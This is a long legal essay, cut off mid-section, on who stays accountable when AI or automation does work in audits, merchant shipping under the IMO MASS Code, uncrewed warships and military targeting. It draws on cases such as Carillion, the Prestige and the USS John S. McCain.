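On 31 March 2026 the PCAOB asked the public about its strategic priorities (request 2026-001). The board lists 71 letters in reply, including some from the largest audit firms, investors, Senator Elizabeth Warren and the company Agentic CPA (PCAOB, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reported that auditors wanted guidance on AI. In June the board made a second request, about its plans for new standards. In letters quoted in Going Concern's *Firms (and Some Guy Obsessed With China) Have Weighed in*,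 EY warned that premature or overly prescriptive standards could hinder innovation, and PwC thought the standards might eventually need to change.

In its draft strategic plan for 2026 to 2030, the PCAOB (2026) commits only to assessing whether auditors need more guidance on AI. A new standard on firms' quality control, which the SEC gave final clearance in November, will take effect sooner, on 15 December (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026).

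### Does a person have to do the work?

One of the standards that AS 1000 replaced required "persons" with adequate training and experience to perform the audit. ISA (UK) 220 similarly defines the audit team as partners, staff and other individuals. A firm could fairly complain that this wording favours a trainee over a better tool. The team includes a trainee who reads forty lift contracts but not a tested system that reads all 4,000 with fewer mistakes, and the firm may have to pay someone to repeat or review the system's work. The complaint is strongest for tasks with a clear right answer, such as matching invoices to payments.

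In the letters that Going Concern quotes, the largest firms make a more modest request for guidance on how present standards apply to AI. In the quoted passages, none of them objects to the word "person".

The main reason to keep the word is accountability. Mark Babington, the FRC's director of regulatory standards, said when the guidance came out that "it is people - the firms and Responsible Individuals - who are accountable". Responsible Individuals are the people a firm authorises to sign audit reports. Unlike a program, they have a reason to refuse to sign when a client's finance director wants a clean opinion, because they can lose that status. This is a good argument for requiring a person to form the opinion, but a much weaker one for requiring a person at every step beneath it. The FRC's contract example already omits a human check of each score.

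### KPMG and Carillion

The case of Carillion, a large British construction and services company, shows how the FRC punishes both a firm and its partners for the same audits, though AI was not at issue. On 1 March 2017 KPMG gave Carillion's 2016 accounts an unqualified opinion. In July and September that year the company announced expected provisions of £1.045 billion, mainly for losses on contracts, and in January 2018 it went into liquidation.

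The FRC found that KPMG had repeatedly failed to gather enough evidence or to challenge Carillion's management. In the 2016 audit, staff completed some procedures more than six weeks after the partner, Peter Meehan, signed the report, and some records of their work were misleading. Meehan therefore had no proper basis for being satisfied with the opinion. The FRC announced its penalties in *Sanctions against KPMG LLP, KPMG Audit plc and two former partners* (2023).

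| Who | Accounts | Fine, after a 30% discount | Other sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG LLP | 2014–2016 | £18.55 million | Severe reprimand; declaration that the audit reports did not meet requirements; order to prevent a recurrence |
| Peter Meehan, engagement partner | 2014–2016 | £350,000 | Severe reprimand; ten-year exclusion from ICAEW |
| KPMG Audit Plc | 2013 | £2.45 million | Severe reprimand; declaration that the audit report did not meet requirements |
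| Darren Turner, engagement partner | 2013 | £70,000 | Severe reprimand |

KPMG LLP also paid £5.3 million towards the cost of the investigations. Its fine was 53 times Meehan's, but it went on auditing, while Meehan lost his professional membership. His exclusion runs alongside an earlier one of the same length, from a separate case about misleading the FRC's inspectors. Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers, reports that KPMG paid £14.4 million in that case.

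Even if an AI tool had finished the late procedures overnight, Meehan would have had no proper basis for the opinion without someone reviewing the results before he signed. In *AI – the future of audit*, Jones and Highley (2026) think an AI error is unlikely to be a defence by itself. They expect FRC investigators to ask why the firm chose the tool, how the firm tested it, and why the team trusted the output.

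The FRC still pursues firms and partners together. Its *Sanctions against KPMG LLP and Nick Plumb*, published in June 2025, announced penalties for both the firm and Plumb, the engagement partner, over an audit of Carr's Group. In the United States, inspectors review audits routinely but do not impose penalties themselves. Gadzhieva reports that PCAOB inspectors have already faulted firms for using AI to search for suspicious accounting entries without documenting how they had calibrated it or dealt with false alarms. She names no firm or inspection report, so it is hard to tell how common the problem is. She also mentions a PCAOB board member's fear that inspectors might demand so much documentation that AI becomes more expensive to defend than manual sampling.

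### Why many investors cannot sue

A fine does not compensate anyone who relied on a bad audit when buying shares, and English law often gives such a buyer no claim against the auditor. Caparo Industries bought shares in Fidelity, an electronics company, then took it over and sued Fidelity's auditors, Touche Ross, for negligence. Caparo alleged that Fidelity's reported profit of £1.3 million should have been a loss of about £400,000. The courts had to decide whether the auditors would owe Caparo a duty of care if this were true.

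In *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care, either as an existing shareholder or as an outside investor. The Court of Appeal had thought that they owed it one as an existing shareholder only. An adviser is liable for financial loss caused by a statement only if the adviser knew who would receive it and for what specific purpose, and the recipient relied on it. Parliament required audits so that shareholders could exercise their rights together at a general meeting, for example by removing the directors, not to help people decide whether to buy shares.

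The ruling protects auditors from claims by everyone who traded on a set of accounts, which could total many times the audit fee. It is hard on investors, since people deciding whether to buy shares are among the most obvious readers of audited accounts. Using AI does not change this. If the contract tool missed a large misstatement at the lift company, someone who bought shares relying on the opinion would have the same difficulty claiming against the auditor as Caparo did.

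The company itself can sue, because it hired the auditor. Carillion's liquidator brought a £1.3 billion claim against KPMG, and the firm settled, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK's FRC Fines KPMG, Two Former Partners Over Carillion Audit* (2023). The claim was meant to recover losses for Carillion's creditors, according to Accountancy Age's *KPMG handed record fine over audit failures in Carillion demise* (2023). Shareholders of an insolvent company receive money from such a settlement only if some remains after creditors are paid in full.

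## The merchant ship's master, on board or ashore

A ship's master may have only minutes to correct a navigation mistake, while an audit partner who doubts the evidence can delay signing the report. Maritime law developed on the assumption that the master would be on board when such a mistake happened. An international code that took effect on 1 July 2026 provides for cargo ships with nobody on board, steered by software under a master in an office ashore.

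### Why a ship needs a master

Article 94 of the Law of the Sea Convention requires a flag state to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over its ships. As part of this duty, the state must ensure that each ship has a qualified master, particularly in seamanship, navigation, communications and marine engineering. No state governs the high seas, so the flag state needs someone on whom it can impose duties there. Article 98, for example, requires the flag state to make masters help people in danger at sea.

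Under chapter V, regulation 34-1 of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), no one, including the ship's owner and charterer, may stop the master from taking a decision that the master considers necessary for safety of life or the marine environment. An owner with a late cargo therefore can't lawfully order the master to leave harbour in a dangerous storm. *MASS*, an article in the Nautical Institute's members' magazine, describes the master's authority at sea as "supreme and overriding".

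Rule 5 of the 1972 collision regulations requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing" and by all other available means. Rule 2 holds owners, masters and crews responsible for neglecting any precaution that good seamanship requires, even if they obey the other rules.

None of these provisions expressly requires the master to be on board. Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, reads article 94 as concerned with qualified and effective control, wherever the master exercises it. The lookout rule is harder to meet. A remote master with cameras and microphones can plausibly claim to keep watch by sight and hearing, but that claim is much harder to make for software working alone.

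### What the MASS Code provides

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* on 21 May 2026. The Code defines a MASS as a ship that can operate, to a varying degree, independently of human interaction. The technology has to supplement or replace work that the crew would otherwise do in running the ship, and a better autopilot alone does not qualify. The Code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), and excludes warships.

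The Code requires the operator to describe each mode of operation function by function, rather than sorting ships into fixed levels of autonomy. The description has to state whether each function is autonomous or remotely operated, who or what supervises it, and from where. The mode can change during a voyage. A container ship might leave port with a remote operator steering, then cross open water with software choosing the course while the remote operator watches.

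Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees a contradiction because the Code defines "autonomous" as working without human intervention but requires human oversight. The two are compatible if a function can run by itself while a person stands ready to take over. But she is right that the oversight requirement leaves little room for a ship that nobody supervises.

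A remote operations centre is a place off the ship where people can operate some or all of the ship's functions. It needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. Only one location may control the ship at a time, and displays on the ship and in the centre must show which location has control.

Under the Code, the people in charge, on board or ashore, should be able to understand what the system is doing and override it. They should have "ample time and sufficient information" to grasp the situation before they take control. The override for the navigation system should be simple, immediate and independent of that system. The system should not use or change a voyage plan until the master has approved it. A master who only lent her name, as Utah's named prescriber may, would not be doing the job the Code describes.

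In every mode, a human master is responsible for the ship's safe operation "at all times". The master may work from a remote operations centre, but must be on board if anyone else is. Appleton (2025), in *Union gets results for seafarer safety at IMO committee*, reports that Nautilus, a union for ships' officers, had argued strongly for this requirement to be on board. The rule protects the people on board, who would otherwise have to rely on a distant commander in a fire.

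### Can one master command several ships?

The Code neither permits nor forbids one master to command several ships at once. Only one master may be responsible for a given ship at any moment, but no provision limits a master to one ship. Several provisions are written on the assumption that a centre will run more than one ship. Such a centre needs a crewing document for each ship and an overall watchkeeping plan, which every flag state concerned must approve. A workstation that shows alerts from several ships should let its operator pass one ship's alerts to a colleague.

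IMO's members left the gap deliberately. A draft submission by Germany, in the Council of the EU's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), says that a joint working group of IMO committees had supported the idea in principle and left others to settle the conditions. Nobody settled them, and the draft proposed postponing the question until states had some experience with the Code. Appleton reports that IMO's safety committee postponed it in June 2025.

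Shipping companies would save more money if one master could command several uncrewed ships, so they have an obvious reason to want the law to allow it. The industry is also preparing for ships to share equipment. The classification societies, which inspect and certify ships, wrote in IACS's *Comments of substance on document MSC 11156* (2026) that they expected one workstation to connect to several ships under certain conditions.

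Emergencies are the main difficulty for a master with two ships. Under the Code, when an emergency alarm sounds, dedicated operators "including the master" should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over. The master could do this for one ship if somebody relieved her of the other, but not if both ships had an emergency at once or no qualified relief was in the building. A flag state that approved this arrangement would need to require at least a second master on call. The Code suggests similar caution for the centre as a whole, where adding a second ship may require the flag state to review the assumptions on which it approved the first.

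### When command passes, or the link fails

A ship may have several masters in succession during one voyage. For example, a remote control centre in Norway could hand a ship to a centre in Singapore when the Norwegian working day ends. The incoming master should have enough time to understand the ship's situation and become familiar with the ship and the centre before taking responsibility. The ship must remain under control throughout the transfer.

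These provisions work well for a planned handover. After a sudden failure at the first centre, the incoming master may have to choose between taking over a ship she does not yet understand and leaving it without an effective commander. The Code requires that safe transfer be possible in such an emergency, but it does not specify when responsibility passes if the first master loses control before the second is ready to take command.

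If the link to shore fails, the ship should, when necessary, enter a "fallback state" that the designers have chosen and tested in advance, such as stopping, holding position or anchoring. The flag state approves the choices. A ship may need more than one, because stopping is sensible in open water but dangerous in a busy shipping lane. The fallback should avoid harm to people, other ships and the environment until normal operation resumes.

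The master remains responsible during the link failure, even though she can't send a command. Leite Neves da Luz calls this kind of problem a "capability gap", in which the law can identify the responsible person but that person lacks the information, time or means to act. It seems fair to blame a master who sailed with an untested fallback or ignored a weakening signal, but it would be harsh to blame her for what the ship did after a link in good condition failed without warning. The Code does not require a court to do so.

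### What the Code leaves to national law

The Code is not binding, so each flag state decides whether to use it. The Code contains no rules on civil or criminal liability. Each flag state also decides whether the international training and watchkeeping standards for seafarers apply to jobs in a remote operations centre, although the Code recommends qualifications at least as high as those standards require. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that members saw no need at this stage for separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks. National courts may therefore have to decide how much a master can leave to software, as the English Court of Appeal decided in *Mazur* how much solicitors can leave to their staff.

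Kasimatis, of the classification society DNV, lists the practical division of responsibility between ship, master and centre among the questions still open in *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*. National authorities also need to be able to reach the master. Haynes Boone's *UK sets out the future regulation of autonomous vessels* describes British plans to let a "MASS master" work away from the ship with the same overall responsibility. The plans would also require a person or company based or registered in the UK to answer, in certain circumstances, if the authorities could not take action against the master.

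IMO plans to replace the voluntary Code with a binding one. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives July 2030 as the deadline for adoption and January 2032 for entry into force. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. In the meantime, states are to collect evidence in an "experience-building phase", but the committee ran out of time to design it in May. It will resume that work at its next session, which IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) schedules for 14 to 18 December. As of early December, therefore, there are no results, and whether several ships can share one master remains open.

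### Pilots, an older form of divided control

Ships' masters have long been responsible for their ships even while somebody else directs them. A pilot is a local expert who boards a ship to guide it through a harbour or channel, and many ports require one. British law defines a pilot as a person "not belonging to a ship who has the conduct thereof". The pilot decides course and speed, but the master keeps command and must intervene if the pilot is plainly putting the ship in danger. Intervening is difficult in practice because the pilot is there for knowing the water better than the master does.

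British owners could once escape liability for a collision by proving that a compulsory pilot was solely to blame. Parliament abolished this defence in the Pilotage Act 1913, with effect from 1918. Under section 16 of the Pilotage Act 1987, compulsory pilotage does not affect the liability of the owner or master for damage the ship causes. Section 22 limits the pilot's liability to £1,000 plus the pilotage charge. The owner, who earns the freight and can insure the ship, therefore bears almost the whole loss.

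Two Supreme Court cases led American law to a more complicated result. In *The China* (1868), a British steamship leaving New York under a compulsory pilot sank the brig *Kentucky*. Only the pilot was at fault. The court still held the ship liable, because maritime law allows a victim to claim against the vessel itself, have it arrested and recover from its value. The justices thought a remedy against the pilot alone would often be "a mere delusion".

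In *Homer Ramsdell Transportation Co. v. La Compagnie Générale Transatlantique* (1901), a French liner under a compulsory pilot damaged a New York pier. Maritime law did not then cover damage to piers, so the pier's operator had to sue the shipping company under ordinary common law. It lost because the court reasoned that an employer is liable for its servants, but the company had not freely chosen this pilot. Together, the cases mean that the victim of a compulsory pilot can claim against the ship but not against the owner's other property. If the ship has sunk, the victim may recover very little.

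An owner whose navigation software causes a collision probably could not rely on *Homer Ramsdell* to avoid liability. The French company avoided it because the law had required it to take the pilot, whereas an owner chooses its software. The result might differ if a port required every arriving ship to let the port's own system steer it. *The China* is more useful to victims, since the ship was liable there regardless of who employed the person directing it. But the pilot in that case had been careless, and a court would still have to decide whether a program's mistake can count as the ship's fault.

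Another reason pilotage is an imperfect model is that a pilot is a licensed person who can explain a decision on the bridge and lose the licence for a bad one. The master also stands beside the pilot and has the same view, while a remote master may see only what the ship's sensors have detected.

### The *Prestige*: three kinds of answerability

In November 2002 the *Prestige*, a Bahamian tanker carrying about 77,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, suffered serious hull damage in a storm off north-west Spain. The Spanish authorities refused it shelter and ordered it out to sea. Six days later it broke in two and sank, and its oil polluted the coasts of Spain and France.

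The master, Apostolos Mangouras, faced the criminal charges. Spain held him for 83 days before the ship's insurer paid his €3 million bail. A provincial court acquitted him of an environmental crime in 2013, but in 2016 Spain's Supreme Court convicted him of causing the pollution through recklessness and sentenced him to two years in prison. His case shows that a master can be criminally liable even when officials ashore made some of the most important decisions.

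The owner's civil liability followed different rules, set by an international convention on oil pollution. A tanker's registered owner must pay without proof of fault, but normally only up to a limit based on the ship's size, which was about €22.8 million for the *Prestige*. The convention also protects the crew from compensation claims unless they acted intentionally or recklessly. Once the Supreme Court had found recklessness, Mangouras lost that protection, and the court refused to let the owner rely on the limit. In 2017 a Spanish court put the damage at more than €1.5 billion, far more than any master could pay, and Spain pursued the insurer through the English courts for years.

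The Bahamas, as flag state, had a duty to other states to inspect the ship, see that a qualified master commanded it, and investigate the loss. It published an investigation but paid no compensation. Spain sued the American Bureau of Shipping, the classification society that had certified the tanker, and lost in a US appeals court in 2012.

Remote command would make such a prosecution harder. Spain could arrest Mangouras because rescuers had brought him ashore there. If he had been running the ship from an office abroad, Spain would have had to seek his extradition. This is a good reason for rules like the British proposal for a locally based person or company, although that proposal would help British authorities, not Spanish ones.

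### A collision with two minutes' warning

Suppose a 150-metre container ship with nobody on the bridge is heading north at 12 knots on a clear night in British waters, while its master is in a remote operations centre. A tanker on its starboard (right) side is crossing its path, heading west at the same speed, so the collision regulations require the container ship to give way. The Code gives autonomous ships no privilege over others. The software miscalculates the tanker's course, predicts that it will pass safely behind, and takes no action. Two minutes before impact, it detects the error and alerts the master.

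Each ship is then about 740 metres from the point where their paths meet. IMO's manoeuvring standards allow a ship this size to travel up to 675 metres forward while turning through a right angle, and up to 2,250 metres during an emergency stop, so the ship may be unable to stop in time. If it only just meets the turning standard, the master must start a hard turn within about ten seconds to be sure of staying short of the tanker's path. After that, avoiding a collision also depends on what the tanker does. The master spends forty seconds working out what the software has misread, then orders the turn, and the ships collide.

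The master's criminal liability depends mainly on what happened before the alert. Under British regulations, the master, the owner and anyone else responsible for the conduct of the vessel can be prosecuted if it breaks the collision rules, but each has a defence if they took all reasonable precautions. The Merchant Shipping Act 1995 defines a master as anyone except a pilot who has "command or charge of a ship", which seems wide enough to include a person ashore. Forty seconds is a reasonable time to understand an unfamiliar situation at night, so she has a strong defence if the alert was the first sign of trouble. Her defence would be much weaker if the tanker had been visible on her screen for ten minutes while she dealt with another ship.

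If the ships had collided on the high seas, article 97 of the Law of the Sea Convention would allow only the flag state or the master's state of nationality to prosecute her. The country she was in might be neither, and the drafters did not foresee that a master could be in a third state during a collision.

The owner can be liable in civil law even if she is not convicted. Courts in Britain and many other countries divide collision damage according to each ship's fault. The container ship's lookout failed and the ship did not give way, so its share would be large. The tanker may also be at fault, because a ship with the right of way must act once the other cannot avoid a collision alone. If a court divided the blame 80 to 20 and the tanker suffered £10 million of damage, the container ship's owner would owe £8 million, subject to any limit on liability, and could recover a fifth of its own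 loss.

The container ship's owner might argue that the master did her best and that nobody can blame a program. English courts forgive imperfect decisions in a sudden emergency, but mainly when the other ship created it, and here the danger came from the container ship's own navigation. The tanker's owner could also point to earlier human faults, such as inadequate testing or a warning that came too late to use. The case is more difficult if no careful owner could have found the error, because the law on collisions generally requires fault. Either owner may then have a claim against the software's supplier.

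The flag state must separately explain why it approved a system that could leave the master only two minutes when the Code calls for ample time. It owes other states an inquiry if the collision caused serious damage, though the tanker's owner could rarely claim compensation from that state. The Code recommends that operators keep the ship's data, including a record of automated decisions, for at least 30 days. Those records should show when the sensors first detected the tanker and what the master's screen displayed.

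## Uncrewed warships and the commissioned officer

The MASS Code allows a merchant ship's master to work ashore, but it does not cover warships. Article 29 of the Law of the Sea Convention defines a warship, and lawyers disagree about whether a vessel with nobody on board can meet the definition.

### Article 29 and the end of privateering

Until the mid-nineteenth century, governments licensed privateers, privately owned ships that attacked enemy vessels in wartime. Governments did not always control them, and some privateers abused their licences. The Paris Declaration abolished privateering in 1856, but states still wanted to use merchant ships in war. In 1907 a Hague convention set conditions for converting a merchant ship into a warship. In *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships*, Imura, a legal adviser to Japan's navy, traces article 29 to those conditions.

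Article 29 has four requirements:

- **Armed forces ownership.** The ship must belong to a state's armed forces.
- **External marks.** It must carry marks that show its nationality, which a navy can paint on an uncrewed hull as easily as on any other.
- **A commissioned officer in command.** The government must have commissioned the officer, whose name must appear in the official list of officers.
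- **A disciplined crew.** The ship must be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline".

The vessel must also be a ship, a word the Convention does not define. This requirement is becoming less of an obstacle for uncrewed craft. *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* (Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues, 2025) reports that Britain registered 23 of them as vessels in 2021.

Software cannot be the commissioned officer. *From technology to law*, an academic article on sea drones, points out that only persons can be members of the armed forces, so an AI would need legal personality before a government could commission it.

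In peacetime, a warship's main privilege is immunity. Foreign officials cannot board it without its commander's permission, and if it breaks a coastal state's rules, that state can only protest or order it to leave its waters. Schmitt and Goddard (2017), in *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*, note that other government ships on non-commercial service have almost the same immunity. Warship status matters more in war, when only warships may exercise belligerent rights, which include attacking the enemy, searching and capturing merchant ships, and enforcing a blockade.

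### Can the officer and crew be somewhere else?

The United States accepts that a warship's commander and crew can be remote. The *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*, which the U.S. Marine Corps (2022) issues jointly with the Navy and Coast Guard, allows an uncrewed vessel with a remote commander and crew to be commissioned as a Navy ship, or "USS". The Newport Manual, the U.S. Naval War College's guide to the law of naval warfare, also accepts this arrangement. According to the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025), the officer and crew may be ashore or on another ship even if the vessel "operates independently of human decision-making".

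Cheema and Sarandinaki (2024), two US Navy lawyers writing in a personal capacity, defend this reading in *The Warship's Remote Operator*. They argue that the purpose of the 1907 conditions was to put ships under state oversight and military discipline, not to put people on board. A sailor at a console in California is subject to both. Imura agrees, but only if a human operates the vessel or can veto its decisions, because a commander must know what the vessel is doing. His limit seems sensible, since it is hard to say that a crew mans a ship it cannot influence after launch.

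Schmitt and Goddard reject warship status for uncrewed vessels. They think remote control stretches the meaning of command and that an empty ship is not "manned" in the plain sense of the word, though they accept that the criteria may loosen over time. *From technology to law* accepts remote command but says a crew must be aboard, even if it only operates the guns. The paper says article 29 explicitly requires this, but the words "on board" do not appear there.

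The history of privateering favours the American reading, because a drone that naval personnel operate under orders poses little of the danger that privateers did. But most support for that reading comes from the United States, which has not ratified the Convention, and from people close to its navy. *From technology to law* finds little evidence of what other states think. Australia puts uncrewed craft in a broader class of "naval vessels". Ukraine calls its MAGURA attack boats drones or weapons and does not appear to have registered them as ships.

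Others classify at least some uncrewed craft as weapons or as equipment of the ship that controls them. The Newport Manual treats the expendable, explosive-laden boats used by Russia and Ukraine as weapons. *From technology to law* would classify every armed sea drone with no one aboard as a weapon, by analogy with mines and torpedoes. Germany's naval manual, as Schmitt and Goddard describe it, gives an uncrewed craft immunity to the extent that a ship with immunity controls it.

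### If a foreign navy seizes it, or it attacks

In December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel seized an American underwater drone about 50 nautical miles off the Philippines. The drone was working with the *Bowditch*, a US government survey ship. The US government demanded it back as a "sovereign immune vessel of the United States", and China returned it five days later without settling the legal question.

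| View of the uncrewed vessel | Who holds it | If a foreign navy seizes it in peacetime | If it attacks in wartime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warship with a remote officer and crew | US Navy; Newport Manual; Imura, if a human can intervene | The seizure violates its immunity | It may attack as a warship and exercise other belligerent rights |
| Weapon, or equipment of its parent ship | Newport Manual, for expendable explosive boats; *From technology to law*, for all armed drones without a crew aboard; German Navy, on immunity | Its immunity depends on the controlling ship or on its use by the state | The state using it makes the attack; the drone has no belligerent rights of its own |
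| Not a warship without people aboard | Schmitt and Goddard; *From technology to law* | It may still have immunity as a government ship or state property | It cannot attack as a warship, but a state may still use it as a weapon |

The choice of view therefore matters less in a peacetime seizure than it might seem, though it matters more if the seizure involves force. According to *From technology to law*, violence against a warship may amount to an "armed attack", which allows the flag state to use force in self-defence, but destroying a weapon would not by itself be an armed attack. A weapon would also have no right of passage through another country's territorial sea. In war, an enemy may capture or sink the vessel on any view, because immunity does not apply between enemies.

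Denying armed drones warship status does not prohibit their use. A destroyer may launch one at an enemy frigate, as it may launch a torpedo, if the attack complies with the laws of war. The status matters more for blockades and searches, where the drone would need rights of its own. Even with those rights, it would struggle to inspect a merchant ship's cargo without people to send aboard.

For American forces, the handbook requires that belligerent acts from any platform, "manned or unmanned and however classified", be directed and carried out by military commanders and personnel. A commander's personal criminal liability for an unlawful attack does not depend on article 29.

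### The commanding officer's responsibility

Under US Navy Regulations, a commanding officer's responsibility for the ship is "absolute", unless a competent authority has relieved the officer of it or the regulations provide otherwise. The officer may delegate authority to subordinates to carry out details, but delegation "shall in no way relieve" the officer of continued responsibility for the safety, well-being and efficiency of the whole command. The officer of the deck, who runs the ship during a watch, is also responsible for doing that job properly, but this does not reduce the commanding officer's responsibility.

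A captain's "absolute" responsibility does not by itself make the captain guilty of an offence. The Navy can remove a captain because it has lost confidence in the captain's ability to command, without proving an offence. To convict a captain of dereliction of duty, however, a court martial needs proof of at least negligence. Nothing in the rule on delegation suggests that handing a task to software would relieve a captain of responsibility any more than handing it to a sailor would.

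### The USS *John S. McCain*

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer *John S. McCain* was approaching Singapore through one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. Its captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the speed at once. He ordered another sailor to take over speed control at the next console. While making the change on their touch screens, the sailors unknowingly transferred the steering as well. The helmsman found that his controls no longer worked and reported a loss of steering.

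The ship had been holding its course with a little right rudder. The transfer centred the rudder, so the ship began to turn left. When Sanchez ordered the crew to slow down, they at first slowed only one of the two propellers, which sharpened the turn. About three minutes after the helmsman's report, the destroyer collided with the tanker *Alnic MC*, killing ten American sailors.

In a report published that November, the Navy concluded that the collision was avoidable and criticised Sanchez's judgement, including his decision to delay bringing extra sailors on watch against his officers' advice. The sailors at the controls did not understand the steering system well enough, and some were on loan from a cruiser with different controls. The Navy repeated that a captain's responsibility is absolute, but concluded that no single person bore full responsibility for the accident.

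The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, put more of the blame on the Navy as an organisation. In 2019 it found that the probable cause was a lack of effective Navy oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. It also found that the crew was steering in a backup mode that let one console take control from another unilaterally, and that the design of the touch screens made the crew's errors more likely.

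| Who | Action taken |
|---|---|
| Vice Admiral Joseph Aucoin, commander of the Seventh Fleet | Lost his command two days after the collision, the fleet's fourth serious accident of the year |
| Commander Alfredo Sanchez, captain | Lost his command in October 2017; pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty in May 2018; received a reprimand, forfeited $6,000 in pay and agreed to retire |
| Commander Jessie Sanchez, second in command | Lost his post in October 2017 |
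| Chief Petty Officer Jeffery Butler, who was responsible for training sailors on the steering system | Pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty; reduced by one rank |

Prosecutors had also charged the captain with negligent homicide and hazarding a vessel, but they dropped those charges in a plea agreement. The Navy later decided to replace the faulty touch-screen throttles on its destroyers with physical ones. The faulty design did not excuse the captain, because he was responsible for whether his crew could use the equipment they had.

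The accident raises a concern about remote command. The *McCain*'s sailors lost track of which of two neighbouring consoles was steering the ship, even though their captain was on the same bridge. Control of an uncrewed vessel may pass between a console on a destroyer and another on shore, and no one would be aboard to notice if neither was steering.

### The vessel that sailed with the *Theodore Roosevelt*

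In 2023, the US Navy sent four prototype vessels to the western Pacific. According to Cheema and Sarandinaki, it controlled them from a centre in Port Hueneme, California, and from another Navy ship in the region.

On 8 October 2026, the aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* and its escorts deployed with an uncrewed surface vessel. The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (2026) reports that no earlier strike group had deployed with an uncrewed vessel too large to stow on a ship. Hung Cao, the acting Navy secretary, called the vessel a "force multiplier" when he announced the deployment and invited his audience to imagine "having more guns out there".

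*US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Navy would not identify the vessel. The Maritime Executive suggests that it is *Seahawk*, a prototype that practised refuelling from a destroyer in September. *Seahawk* was unarmed when the Navy received it in 2021, and Cao's remark does not establish that the deployed vessel carries weapons. Outsiders do not know who commands the vessel or what it carries, so they cannot tell whether it meets even the American definition of a warship.

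### If the controlling ship is lost

Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raises a problem that article 29 does not address. Suppose an enemy sinks a destroyer that is controlling an uncrewed vessel. If the uncrewed vessel's commanding officer is on a carrier or ashore, she is still in command, as a captain asleep in a cabin is, but she needs another way to control the vessel. Another ship can help only if it is within reach and has the right equipment.

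If she was on the destroyer and died, the uncrewed vessel has no commander. Navy regulations pass command of a crewed warship to the next eligible officer on board, but an uncrewed vessel has no officers on board. The Navy could avoid this gap by naming a successor on another ship before the vessel sails. If it had not, the vessel would probably remain a warship until a superior appointed someone, because a crewed warship does not lose its status when its captain dies. But any new attack the vessel started with no one directing it would breach the rule in the U.S. Marine Corps handbook that military personnel must direct belligerent acts.

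Those who regard the vessel as a weapon would care more about making it safe. Under another Hague convention of 1907, an unanchored contact mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control. *From technology to law* proposes the same time limit for sea drones. In the German view, the vessel might also lose its immunity along with the ship that controlled it. A neutral country that found it drifting offshore might then feel free to keep it, although the United States would still claim it as state property.

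### A civilian mariner on board

During the 2023 deployment, two of the prototypes, *Ranger* and *Mariner*, had civilian crews with orders to observe and not to interfere "unless absolutely necessary". Each reportedly had a civilian master mariner on its bridge, someone qualified to captain a merchant ship. News reports also described a large red button that would stop the vessel and return it to manual control within seconds.

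Having a civilian on board does not by itself change a warship's status, because the handbook allows civilians in the crew, but putting a civilian in command does. Cheema and Sarandinaki explain that the vessel would then look like an auxiliary, a naval support ship such as a tanker. An auxiliary has immunity but may not exercise belligerent rights. In their view, the red button makes it even harder to argue that the remote officer has full control.

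Whether the remote officer commands the vessel should depend more on the orders given to the mariner than on the mariner's stop button. A harbour pilot may direct a merchant ship's course and speed without taking command from its master, and a mariner who may stop the vessel only to prevent an accident has less power than that. The officer's claim to command is weak if the orders put the mariner in charge of the vessel, but much stronger if they limit the mariner to safety and require obedience to the officer.

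If the controlling ship sinks, however, the civilian mariner may be the only person able to steer the vessel. The mariner could take it to safety but could not lawfully take over the fighting. The traditional solution is to put a commissioned officer in command before the vessel fights. The Navy did this in August 2017 with the *Lewis B. Puller*, a floating base that had sailed under a civilian master. It commissioned the ship as a warship under a Navy captain and kept civilian mariners in the crew.

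## Command responsibility when AI selects or recommends targets

An army commander may delegate work but stays responsible for how others do it. Army Regulation 600-20, the US Army's policy on command, makes commanders "responsible for everything their command does or fails to do". Those who delegate authority "retain the overall responsibility". For example, if a colonel lets a captain approve artillery strikes and the captain shells the wrong village, the captain answers for that decision, and the colonel has to explain why the captain had that authority and what training came with it.

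Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, applies the same rule to AI. He argues that a commander who lets an autonomous system attack certain kinds of target within set limits has delegated the execution but not the responsibility. As weapons become too fast for anyone to interrupt, he expects the important human decisions to come earlier, when commanders set those limits. Filler is convincing about what commanders should have to explain, but a court cannot imprison a commander without a defined crime and, usually, proof of a guilty state of mind.

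An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. Other software only recommends targets, and a person decides whether to strike. The difference affects which military rules apply and which crimes prosecutors could charge.

### The American directive and its overdue update

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, usually called Directive 3000.09, took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. It requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, argues that neither version makes clear what level is appropriate.

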